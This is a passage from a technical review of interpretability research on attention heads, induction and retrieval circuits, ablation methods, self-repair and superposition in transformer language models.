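| Negative name movers | 2 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Varies | Take over if the name movers are missing |

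The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, "John". These heads depend on V-composition, since they pass on what the duplicate-token and induction heads wrote, and they affect the name movers through Q-composition. Their message has two parts, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from sentences with different names or a different order. If $T$ and $P$ are 1 when the name and position signals are correct and −1 when they are reversed, the score difference was approximately

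$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T.$$

Position therefore mattered more than twice as much as the name. When the position signal is reversed and the name signal is correct, the formula gives −1.32, so the model ranks "John" higher.

To measure how faithful the circuit is, the researchers ablated every attention head outside it and left the MLPs intact. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names, which removes information about who is who while preserving the grammar. The circuit's score difference was 0.46 smaller than the full model's, so it kept 87% of the original.

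That number is weak evidence that the circuit is complete. A simpler version with 13 heads came even closer to the full model's performance, within 0.1, although it left out the backup and negative name movers and a few weaker heads that the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still agreed. The two did agree when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original score difference.

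The researchers used the circuit to correctly predict a weakness. If the model avoids repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it avoid "Mary" even when that is the right answer. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, GPT-2 rated the wrong name more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. The researchers concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

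This is still the most detailed evidence here that heads have distinct jobs, because it covers where each head attends, what it writes and which heads use the result. But it comes from 15 sentence templates and one small model. It also leaves out the MLPs, although the model could no longer do the task when the researchers removed every MLP after the first layer.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, studied larger models and much longer texts. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated document and asking the model a question that only that sentence could answer. In their example, the hidden sentence is that the best thing to do in San Francisco on a sunny day is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

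A head earns credit for a token if the model is writing a token from the hidden sentence and the head's strongest attention is on that same token in the document. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the sentence and $g_h$ the set for which head $h$ earns credit, then

$$\text{retrieval score}_h = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}.$$

A head credited with nine of ten tokens scores 0.9. The researchers averaged each head's score over about 600 tests, which used documents of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and placed the sentence at ten depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

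About 3–6% of heads qualified, while 45–73% scored exactly zero. The tests covered four model families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5), with models of 6 to 34 billion parameters and one mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral 8x7B. The proportion of heads that qualified was similar in all of them, but it depends heavily on the threshold, since fewer than 1% scored above 0.5.

Further training left the retrieval heads largely unchanged. Heads' retrieval scores in a base model correlated at 0.84 to 0.91 with those in its chat, long-context or mixture-of-experts version. Correlations between model families were close to zero, but this is weak evidence that their retrieval heads differ. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so two models could have very similar retrieval heads under different numbers.

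The researchers then used ablation to test whether the models need these heads. A long-context version of Llama 2 7B scored 63.6 on the needle test with the 20 highest-scoring of its 1,024 heads masked, compared with 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. Without the highest-scoring heads, it still wrote fluently but gave false or incomplete answers, such as a suggestion to visit the Golden Gate Bridge.

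Because the researchers chose the heads with the needle test, a drop in the score on that test is partly expected. Their results on other tasks are a better check. They tested a chat version of Mistral 7B on questions that GPT-4 had written from recent news articles, so the model had to take the answers from the text. Masking 50 retrieval heads reduced its score from about 56 to 47.5, and masking 100 reduced it to 32.3, while masking random heads made no significant difference. Masking retrieval heads had little effect when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

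It is less clear that retrieval heads are a separate kind of head. Once a model has copied the first few words of the hidden sentence, an induction head would also attend to the next word, and this would raise its retrieval score. The score alone therefore can't distinguish induction heads from retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but argue that they studied larger models and a different ability.

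### Ordered recall

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested induction heads on a task that closely matches their supposed function. Models saw a series of 14-letter lists, each followed by an exact copy, and then had to copy a final list. The experiment measured how often a model, after recalling one letter, produced the letter that came next in the list.

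Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did this with a probability of 0.98. When the researchers removed the 50 heads with the highest induction scores, the probability fell to 0.28. Removing 50 random heads reduced it only to 0.90. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probability was 0 without the induction heads and 1 without the random ones.

When the researchers removed 100 heads, the contrast largely disappeared. Llama's probability was 0.12 after they removed induction heads and 0.21 after they removed random ones, while Qwen did worse after losing random heads than after losing induction heads. A hundred heads is about a tenth of Llama's total, and the damage was probably too general to reveal much about any particular kind.

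*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the tokens no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

### Score, rank, ablate and compare

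The experiments on retrieval and ordered recall follow a procedure now commonly used to claim that heads are specialised. Researchers score every head on a behaviour, ablate the highest-scoring ones, and compare the damage with that from ablating the same number of random heads. This is much quicker than tracing a circuit by path patching, so it works for models with a thousand heads or more.

A high score shows that a head behaves in a certain way on the test inputs, but no score can reveal a job that nobody thought to test for. If the score uses only attention, as the retrieval score does, it also doesn't show what the head copies. Olsson and colleagues found heads in their larger models that attended exactly as induction heads do but lowered the model's score for the token they attended to. An attention score would have misclassified these as induction heads.

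Ranking heads by score requires a cut-off, and there may be no clear place to put it. Olsson and colleagues describe induction scores as a continuum, though with a clear group of heads far above chance. In the ordered-recall experiment, Llama's heads had an average induction score of about 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The top 50 heads may therefore have scored little higher than the next 50.

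Ablation provides causal evidence, but each result applies only to the task tested and the method used to remove the head. Wang and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, so they used averages instead. Bajaj and colleagues found that making the chosen heads attend evenly to all tokens had a weaker effect than switching them off. Backup heads can also hide the effect of removing a head.

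The comparison with random heads can rule out general damage from masking only if the model still works reasonably well without those heads. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, masking 100 retrieval heads reduced the accuracy of Mistral's step-by-step answers from 45.1% to 2.0%, but masking 100 random heads also reduced it, to 21.3%. The retrieval heads clearly mattered more, although general damage could account for about half of the drop from masking them.

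Random heads may also be a poor control. In the ordered-recall experiment, they matched the induction heads in number but not in layer, so part of the difference could come from where the heads were. In another test, Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 random words and then repeated one of them. Removing 100 random heads made seven of the eight models more likely to continue with the word that had followed it the first time. In such cases, comparing the two ablations exaggerates the effect of removing induction heads, and the intact model is the better reference. A stricter control would use heads from the same layers, chosen so that removing them harms the model's overall predictions as much as removing the induction heads does, much like the control in the experiment on grammar neurons.

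*Beyond Semantics* (2026), by the same group, compared the two kinds of ablation in four models, removing 1, 10, 50 or 100 heads. Removing induction heads reduced the probability of the expected token more than the other kind did in 13 of the 16 comparisons. But the differences were small, with a median of 0.000035 and a maximum of about 0.0002.

A head that passes every step may also have other functions. In the indirect-object circuit, two heads that behave as induction heads on random tokens mainly supply the position of the first "John", and the circuit doesn't use them to predict "went".

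## The case that a single head is the wrong unit

Testing a head on only one task can make it look more specialised than it is. Suppose a researcher calls a head a multiple-choice head because it attends to the right answer in 95% of multiple-choice questions. If such answers make up one in 10,000 positions in ordinary text, and the head attends strongly at one position in 50, multiple choice accounts for less than 0.5% of its strong attention.

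Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text using *HeadVis*, a tool that displays where a head attends across a large dataset, along with the features involved. They found that a head's behaviour on ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. They examined four heads in detail, mostly to see whether one head can do several unrelated jobs. There is weaker evidence on the separate question of whether one job can be spread over several heads.

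### Splitting attention into features

A map of attention shows which token a head attends to, but not which property of the token mattered. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used a learned dictionary to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features plus an error. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so it splits into one term for each pair of features:

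$$(W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j) = \sum_{m,n}\alpha_m(x_i)\,\alpha_n(x_j)\;\phi_m^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,\phi_n + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

Each term is a QK attribution. It is large when both features are strong and the head's QK circuit links them.

For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The table shows how the score from the second "Mary" to "Sue" might break down. The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Kamath and colleagues found.

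| Feature at the second "Mary" | Paired with "comes after Mary" (strength 1.5) | Paired with "name of an aunt or uncle" (strength 2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (strength 2) | 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (strength 1) | 1 × 1.5 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

The total is 5.0, and 4.6 of it comes from two pairs that hardly interact. So even on this one prompt, attention to "Sue" depends on two separate matches.

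An OV attribution measures how much a feature $s$ at the attended position contributes to a feature $t$ at the current position through one head:

$$A_{ij}\,\alpha_s\,\alpha_t\;\phi_t^{\top}W_OW_V\,\phi_s.$$

Both kinds of attribution are limited by the quality of the dictionary. QK attributions also explain only the score for one pair of positions, while the final attention depends on the scores of all the other positions too. For example, a head could attend to names when there are any and to verbs otherwise, by scoring names higher than verbs. Looking at one pair of positions at a time would miss that rule.

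### Induction on sounds

A literal induction head looks for an earlier copy of the current token. Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in Haiku's early layers often work this way, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. In a poem, one middle-layer head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream".

The main QK attribution paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The main OV attribution was the same as in literal induction, where a feature for a line break leads to a feature for predicting one. The head therefore matched loosely only in where it attended, and it still copied the line break it found there.

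Other heads matched translations, opposites, the first items of two lists, or family words such as "aunt" and "uncle". A standard induction score counts only exact matches between tokens, so it misses this behaviour. These findings are consistent with specialisation, because the rhyming head still performs induction, but on features instead of tokens.

### One head with three jobs

The second head was already known from work on how Haiku decides where to break lines. It attends from one line break to the previous one and helps compute the width of the line. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, it also attends from the second part of a split year or word to the first. For example, the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", so the head attends from "776" to "1" and from "ability" to "interpret".

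Handling years and handling split words could be the same job, since both involve joining parts. To check, the researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs. In all three, the years, split words and line breaks formed separate clusters. Clusters can reflect differences that have no effect on attention, so the researchers treat this method as a source of hypotheses. The clusters and the attention patterns together made them fairly confident that the head has three unrelated jobs.

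Even for the simplest of the three heads, the researchers' explanation fitted every example they looked at but made some wrong predictions. The attributions for years paired "1" with the three digits after it, which suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

### A head that may have one general job

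Kamath and colleagues found the third head while studying multiple-choice questions. On the prompt "In what year did World War II end?", the head matched a query feature for the model being about to answer with a key feature for the correct answer. Its OV circuit copied the answer's letter.

The examples that activated this head most strongly in ordinary text contained no multiple-choice questions, but they included other cases where the model was about to repeat something from earlier. The head's OV circuit always copied what was stored at the attended token. Its QK circuit matched features that marked content as relevant with features indicating that the model was about to produce it.

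But the features changed with the context. For example, the query feature for multiple choice and the key feature for classifying sentiment were never active together. The head could therefore have many jobs that follow the same template. Principal component analysis didn't show whether it has one job or many, because the activations formed one continuous cloud.

The researchers then passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. The closest features represented other kinds of relevant content, even though they were almost at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream. The query side showed the same pattern. When they repeated the analysis in the line-width head, starting from years, all the neighbours were about years.

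This is good evidence that the head does one general job, because its weights barely distinguish between the different contexts. Luger and colleagues call this interpretation their best guess but are not fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

### Places that don't belong

The fourth head attends mostly between places, people and teams, but in ordinary text it was hard to see why. Luger and colleagues wrote their own sentences and noticed that the head attended more to the odd one out. From "Madrid", for example, it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

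The test used 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. It does this because its query and key matrices reverse the similarity between a country and its own cities. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.17 in the residual stream. After the matrices were applied, it averaged −0.47, compared with close to zero for cities elsewhere.

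A score of 98% would normally be enough to name a head, and the paper calls this one "same-set suppression". But many examples from ordinary text didn't clearly fit. Some had nothing to do with places, and others had only places from the same region.

In one puzzling example, the fourth head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at the "a". The fourth head then responded to those features. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median attention was 0.27. The rule applied in this case, but someone looking only at the tokens couldn't have seen that. It is still unknown how much of the head's other behaviour the rule covers.

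### Auditing every head in GPT-2 small

Four heads chosen by hand can't show how common multiple jobs are. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, checked all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They placed the outputs of a layer's heads end to end, before the output matrix, and trained an SAE on the result. Each feature direction $d_i$ then has a separate part $d_{i,k}$ for each head $k$, and the head's share of the feature is

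$$\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

If the parts from three heads have lengths 3, 1 and 0, their shares are 75%, 25% and 0%. For each head, the researchers read the ten features in which it had the largest share. All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, so the researchers estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks.

Head 10.2 seemed both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8", and to help complete web addresses. A test without an SAE confirmed this. On each task, removing the head increased the loss more than removing any other head in its layer.

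The 90% figure depends on whether a person sees ten sampled features as related. An answer-selection head could easily fail this test if it had one feature for quizzes and another for dialogue. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some single-job heads for similar reasons.

Their SAEs also revealed a case where the single head was a useful unit and "induction head" was too broad a label. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5 that had looked redundant. Head 5.5 performs induction after a single matching token, while head 5.1 mostly needs at least two. When the researchers altered real passages with longer matches so that only one token matched, head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

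### Attention superposition

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a layer performs more attention behaviours than it has heads, by spreading some of them across several heads. Researchers call these behaviours attention units or attentional features.

Showing that a head has several jobs is not enough to establish that a single head is the wrong unit. As Luger and colleagues point out, a neuron writes to only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. A head's output can span many dimensions, so the line-width head could write information about years in one direction and line widths in another, and later layers could distinguish the two without help from other heads.

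Toy models show why a layer might spread a behaviour across heads. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes an early design based on skip-trigrams, which are patterns where an earlier token and the current one together predict the next. Take "keep … in mind", "keep … at bay" and "keep … under wraps". A head's OV circuit sees only "keep", so one head can't copy a different prediction for each phrase. Two heads can handle all three phrases if each attends to "keep" at the right times:

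| Current token | Heads attending to "keep" | Score of "mind" | Score of "bay" | Score of "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | Head 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| at | Head 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| under | Both | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The sum of the two heads has "wraps" as its top prediction, though neither head does alone. Someone who studied the heads one at a time would find a "mind" head and a "bay" head and miss the "wraps" behaviour. Anthropic studied another toy model in which attentional features formed geometric arrangements like those in the original work on superposition.

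The evidence from real language models is indirect. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders on an 18-layer model. Each transcoder feature moves information between positions using its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When the researchers restricted every feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features attended between seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

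They counted this as moderate support for attention superposition and described the work as preliminary. But a mixture of heads is more flexible than one head, so it could fit better even if the heads were only partly redundant copies of each other. They also found that an SAE covering the heads of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs. This suggests some attention behaviours span more than one layer, though the residual stream also carries the same information to both layers.

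In May 2026, Luger and colleagues were still looking for a confirmed example, in a real language model, of a behaviour that makes no sense in any single head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. Haiku's line-breaking heads don't qualify, because each can be understood by itself.

### Thousands of smaller heads

Attention SAEs describe what a layer's heads write, but not why the heads attended where they did. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, tried to replace the heads altogether. Their method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), trains a new attention layer to reproduce the output of the original. The new layer has far more heads, and each one can read and write only a single direction:

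$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w_v\cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = z_i\,w_o.$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 small heads replaced the 32 original heads in each layer. At each token, only the 128 heads with the largest activations $z_i$ stayed active. Each $z_i$ could then be traced to the earlier tokens that contributed to it.

Many of the small heads had narrower jobs than ordinary heads, such as induction for surnames only. On the prompt "36+62=", three of them carried information about the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 fits all three conditions. For the second number, the conditions were that it ends in 2, is from 55 to 99 and is from 38 to 63, which only 62 meets.

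The researchers compared the small heads with the originals by counting how many original heads it took to account for 90% of each small head's output. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, one original head was enough for about half of the small heads, about a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. By that count, about half of the small heads are spread over more than one original head, although the paper also gives a figure of about 25%.

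Luger and colleagues are looking for a job that heads do together and none does alone, and a job can be spread over two heads without meeting that standard. One of the small heads performs induction for the word "you" and draws almost equally on two original heads. Both of those are induction heads, so they may each be doing the same job.

Lorsa leaves part of the problem unsolved. Its small heads share QK circuits in groups, and these circuits have as many dimensions as the original ones. Shrinking these circuits sharply reduced performance. Most of the small heads were also inactive. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the QK side into a few readable low-dimensional components. Parameter decomposition divides the model's weights instead of its activations.

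Luger and colleagues also object that attention SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all give each unit a single output direction. A behaviour such as copying has to produce many different outputs, so these methods must split it into many units, even if the model implements it with a single mechanism. Finding separate units for "you" and for surnames therefore doesn't show that the model has separate mechanisms for them.

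### Self-repair

When researchers remove a head, other components often make up for the loss, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter language model. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the model's top prediction, and some late MLP layers that normally lowered the score of that prediction lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

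Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on general text. They compared the change in the correct token's score with the change in what the head adds to that score directly:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5) = 0.3$. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and the model sometimes did better without the head.

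Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation, which doesn't require another component to take over. Before computing its final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies whatever is left.

The remaining compensation can hide an entire group of heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, and the gap between the two names' scores changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

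Their method finds such backups by measuring the effect of removing each head, first with the name movers present and then without them, and ranking heads by how much the effect grows. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

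The word "backup" suggests a spare part that waits for a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are already working in the intact model, but against the component that the researcher removes. They varied the signal from a component gradually, with $\lambda = 1$ for the normal signal, 0 for none and −1 for its opposite. A later part's contribution to the right answer roughly followed a straight line:

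$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

If the part contributes 1 on its own and $\gamma$ is −3, it lowers the right answer's score by 2 in normal use and raises it by 1 when the signal is gone. A researcher who compares only those two states sees a gain of 3 and might think a backup had switched on.

In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 later directions the researchers tested had a reliable slope of this kind on a true-or-false task. So did seven of the ten heads they could test in the name circuit, all with a negative $\gamma$. The straight line is a more specific account than Rushing and Nanda thought possible. But the researchers chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words for true and false, so other kinds of component may behave differently.

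Self-repair complicates both sides of the argument about heads, because other heads can compensate when one is removed. This can make a head with a distinct job look unimportant, and it can also make a job look more widely shared than it is. To stop Haiku from completing "Aunt Sally" by induction, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on about 3–10% of its heads. When they prevented the other heads from changing where they attended, fewer than half as many were enough, so much of the apparent spread came from heads that compensated for the intervention.

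### Telling one general job from several

A defender of single heads can reply that some of them only seem to have many jobs because researchers describe those jobs too narrowly. Besides the answer-selection head, Kamath and colleagues found heads in Haiku that attend more when a statement is correct, and others that attend more when it is wrong. The same heads responded to whether a banana is yellow and to whether 18 + 5 is 23. Checking whether two things agree could be a single job that covers both colours and sums.

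Luger and colleagues propose a direct test of whether the line-width head does unrelated jobs. They would replace it with three heads that each produce one of its behaviours, and check that together the three reproduce the original output. Passing this test would be strong evidence if each new head were also much simpler than the old one. Without that condition the test is too easy to pass, since one could divide even a head that only copies words into one part for nouns and another for verbs.

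A more informative test would mix the contexts, for example by pairing a query from a multiple-choice question with a key from the correct label in a sentiment task, which never occur together in normal text. If the answer-selection head has one general job, it should still attend strongly. In the line-width head, a query from a year should not attend to a line break. Strong attention for the mixed pair would show that the QK circuit treats the two contexts alike, but researchers would still have to check whether the OV circuit does too.

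The other requirement is a written rule that predicts where the head will attend in kinds of text not used to form the rule. If the head has several unrelated jobs, a rule based on quizzes and sentiment labels should fail on dialogue. The years after 1986 show why the test must include cases that seem too obvious to check.

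## Does superposition occur in trained language models, and where?

Toy networks show that superposition is possible, while audits of real models suggest that most neurons serve one main function. Both can be true because they concern separate sets of activations, the residual stream and the neurons. Superposition could therefore occur in the stream but not in the neurons.

### Clean neurons need a crowded stream

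Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so about 459,000 neurons write into a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. If even one neuron in 50 represents a feature that no other neuron does, that makes about 9,200 features, more than twice as many as the stream can hold at right angles. So if Cammarata is right that most neurons have a function of their own, the stream would practically have to use superposition, unless most neurons repeat each other or write combinations of a much smaller set of features.

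Many of the results that seem to conflict also come from different parts of the model. Anthropic and OpenAI trained their large dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 on the residual stream, whereas Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap studied neurons. The main exception is Anthropic's 2023 dictionary, with which it found thousands of readable features in the activations of 512 neurons. But those neurons formed the model's only MLP layer, so they were probably under more pressure to represent several features each than neurons in a deep model.

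### Linsefors's argument

Linsefors defended this division in November 2026, arguing that a typical transformer has something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The claim covers only well-trained models that are at or near full capacity, since a model with room to spare has no need to compress anything. There are four premises:

- Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
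- The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
- Correcting the errors is probably not worth the cost.
- A method that splits up a model's weights found fewer working parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

A rough calculation shows why interference could be a problem. With 100 active features in a 4,096-dimensional stream, reading any one of them has a typical error of about 0.16. If all 32 layers read every feature and wrote it back with an independent error of that size, the total error would be about $0.16\sqrt{32} \approx 0.9$, almost as large as the feature itself. This estimate is pessimistic because the stream carries a feature forward unchanged unless a layer rewrites it.

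Experiments on small networks partly support this premise. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* showed that a 50-neuron network that at first seemed to compute 100 functions in superposition owed its advantage to mixed inputs. A similar network did share its neurons between functions when training penalised large errors more heavily. It is unclear whether language-model training favours such sharing.

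The best-supported premise is that the residual stream needs more compression than a layer's neurons do. The neurons only have to hold what their layer is computing, while the stream has to carry the results of every layer and attention head. Layers can relieve some of this pressure by erasing information the model no longer needs, but the stream is still very small relative to what it has to carry.

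Researchers at Anthropic point out that even perfectly readable features have to communicate through the narrow residual stream, which forces the connections between them into superposition. Some of these connections will be "interference weights", accidental links that are useless or harmful to the model. Any two layers of Llama-3.1-8B have about 206 million pairs of neurons between them, and each pair has some overlap whether or not the model uses it. A circuit diagram could therefore show many misleading connections between neurons even if every neuron is labelled correctly.

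### Superposition and scaling laws

If interference in the stream is a large source of error, wider models should do better because their feature directions overlap less. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this idea in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They trained the toy model with different amounts of weight decay to control how much superposition it used. With little superposition, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did too. With strong superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to $1/d$, where $d$ is the width, for many frequency distributions.

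In a model of width $d$, the squared overlap between two random directions averages $1/d$, so doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 halves it. If the loss comes mainly from these overlaps, the loss halves too.

Liu and colleagues then looked at open language models, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The token vectors in the models' output matrices overlapped as they would under strong superposition, and the models' losses fell roughly in inverse proportion to width.

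This is good evidence that the residual stream is crowded at the output end, but some crowding there is unavoidable. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens and only 4,096 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. The result doesn't show that abstract features, such as deception or French law, are equally crowded in the middle of the model. The match with scaling laws is also only indirect evidence, since other theories predict that loss falls as a power of model size without superposition.

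### Do models correct interference?

Linsefors's doubts about error correction can be tested more directly. A network that computes in superposition has to suppress small accidental readings and let real features through, so it should react more to a push along a feature direction than to an equally large push in a direction between two features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for this difference in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026).

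Researchers ran Gemma-2-9B on 30 short snippets of web text and rotated the residual stream at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length the same. They then measured how much the stream changed near the end of the model. Small rotations had almost no effect. They recorded the angle at which the effect passed a threshold, first for two directions separately and then for mixtures of the two.

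The researchers derived one set of candidate features from contrasting prompts. For gender, they averaged the difference between the activations for sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They did the same for other concepts and for natural and programming languages, which gave 33 directions. They also tested SAE features, as well as directions optimised to have a large effect on a later layer.

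Suppose the two directions need angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ to pass the threshold, and a mixture with proportions set by $\varphi$ needs angle $\alpha$. The measurements closely fitted the formula

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

Mixtures are as effective as the original directions if $p$ is 2, after allowing for how sensitive the model is to each, but they need a larger push if $p$ is greater than 2. With $p = 2$, the model's response is a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent directions as the stream has dimensions, so it can't be stronger for a larger number of features than for everything else.

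| Directions | Average $p$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions optimised for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The differences between random texts are the best control because they come from real activations, as the differences between contrasting prompts do, but the paired texts have no concept in common. The result for contrasting prompts also held in five other models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold or the way they measured the effect. As they rotated the candidate directions towards random ones, $p$ fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

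The effect is small, however. If the model is equally sensitive to two directions, an even mixture of them needs a push $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as either direction alone. That is about 5% larger at $p = 2.3$, compared with 41% if the model responded to each feature completely independently. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think they may have underestimated $p$ because their directions only approximate the model's real features. In a toy model with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4, but it dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned.

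A bigger limitation is that the researchers tested only a few dozen candidate directions of each kind, while the residual stream in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions. A model whose features were all at right angles could also have $p$ above 2 if it applied a separate threshold to each feature. The experiment therefore provides evidence that the model meets a requirement for computing in superposition, but it doesn't show that the model has more features than dimensions.

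The experiment also can't show where the correction happens, because the altered stream passes through nearly every attention and MLP block before the measurement. The researchers add that the lack of response to small rotations could be general robustness. In preliminary work, they searched for directions with a high $p$ and found some that didn't behave like features.

These results weaken Linsefors's third premise. Models seem to treat some meaningful directions specially, and if this is error correction, it can't require too many resources to be practical. But the results don't show that the neurons themselves are in superposition, since a model could use neurons that aren't in superposition to correct errors in a residual stream that is.

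### Splitting the weights

Linsefors's last premise depends on parameter decomposition, which divides up a model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Most of its authors work at Goodfire or at MATS, a research training programme. Linsefors is an independent co-author.

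VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. VPD can use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can represent a layer that reads features in superposition. A remainder term covers whatever the subcomponents miss.

Many sums would give the same matrix, so VPD looks for one in which few subcomponents matter on any token. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position, from 0 to 1, and training pushes these values down. The model must still give nearly the same output when VPD removes the unimportant subcomponents, fully or partly and in any combination. Since VPD can't try every combination, it searches for the ones that change the output most and trains against those.

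Suppose one subcomponent helps to predict emoticons. Removing it should not change the model's output on a legal text, whatever else VPD removes at the same time. If the output does change, either the subcomponent also does something else or its estimated importance was too low. This test is stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents together, which could let errors in two of them cancel out.

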